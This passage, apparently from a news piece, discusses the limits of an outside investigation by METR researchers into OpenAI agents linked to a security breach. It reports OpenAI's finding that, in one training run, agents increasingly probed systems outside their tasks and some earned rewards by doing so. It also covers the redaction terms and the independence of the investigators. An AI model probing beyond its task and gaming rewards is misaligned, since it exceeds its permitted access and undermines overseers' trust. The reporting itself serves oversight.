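- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked
- how far the security breach extended

METR's general proposal for such investigations includes the questions about a broader pattern, more serious harm and training. Without answers to them, the findings describe what the agents were trying to do that week but can't establish whether the model has a lasting disposition to behave this way. OpenAI's review offers some evidence that it does. It reports that in one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and some earned rewards by doing so, though no outsider has checked this.

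OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. But they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.
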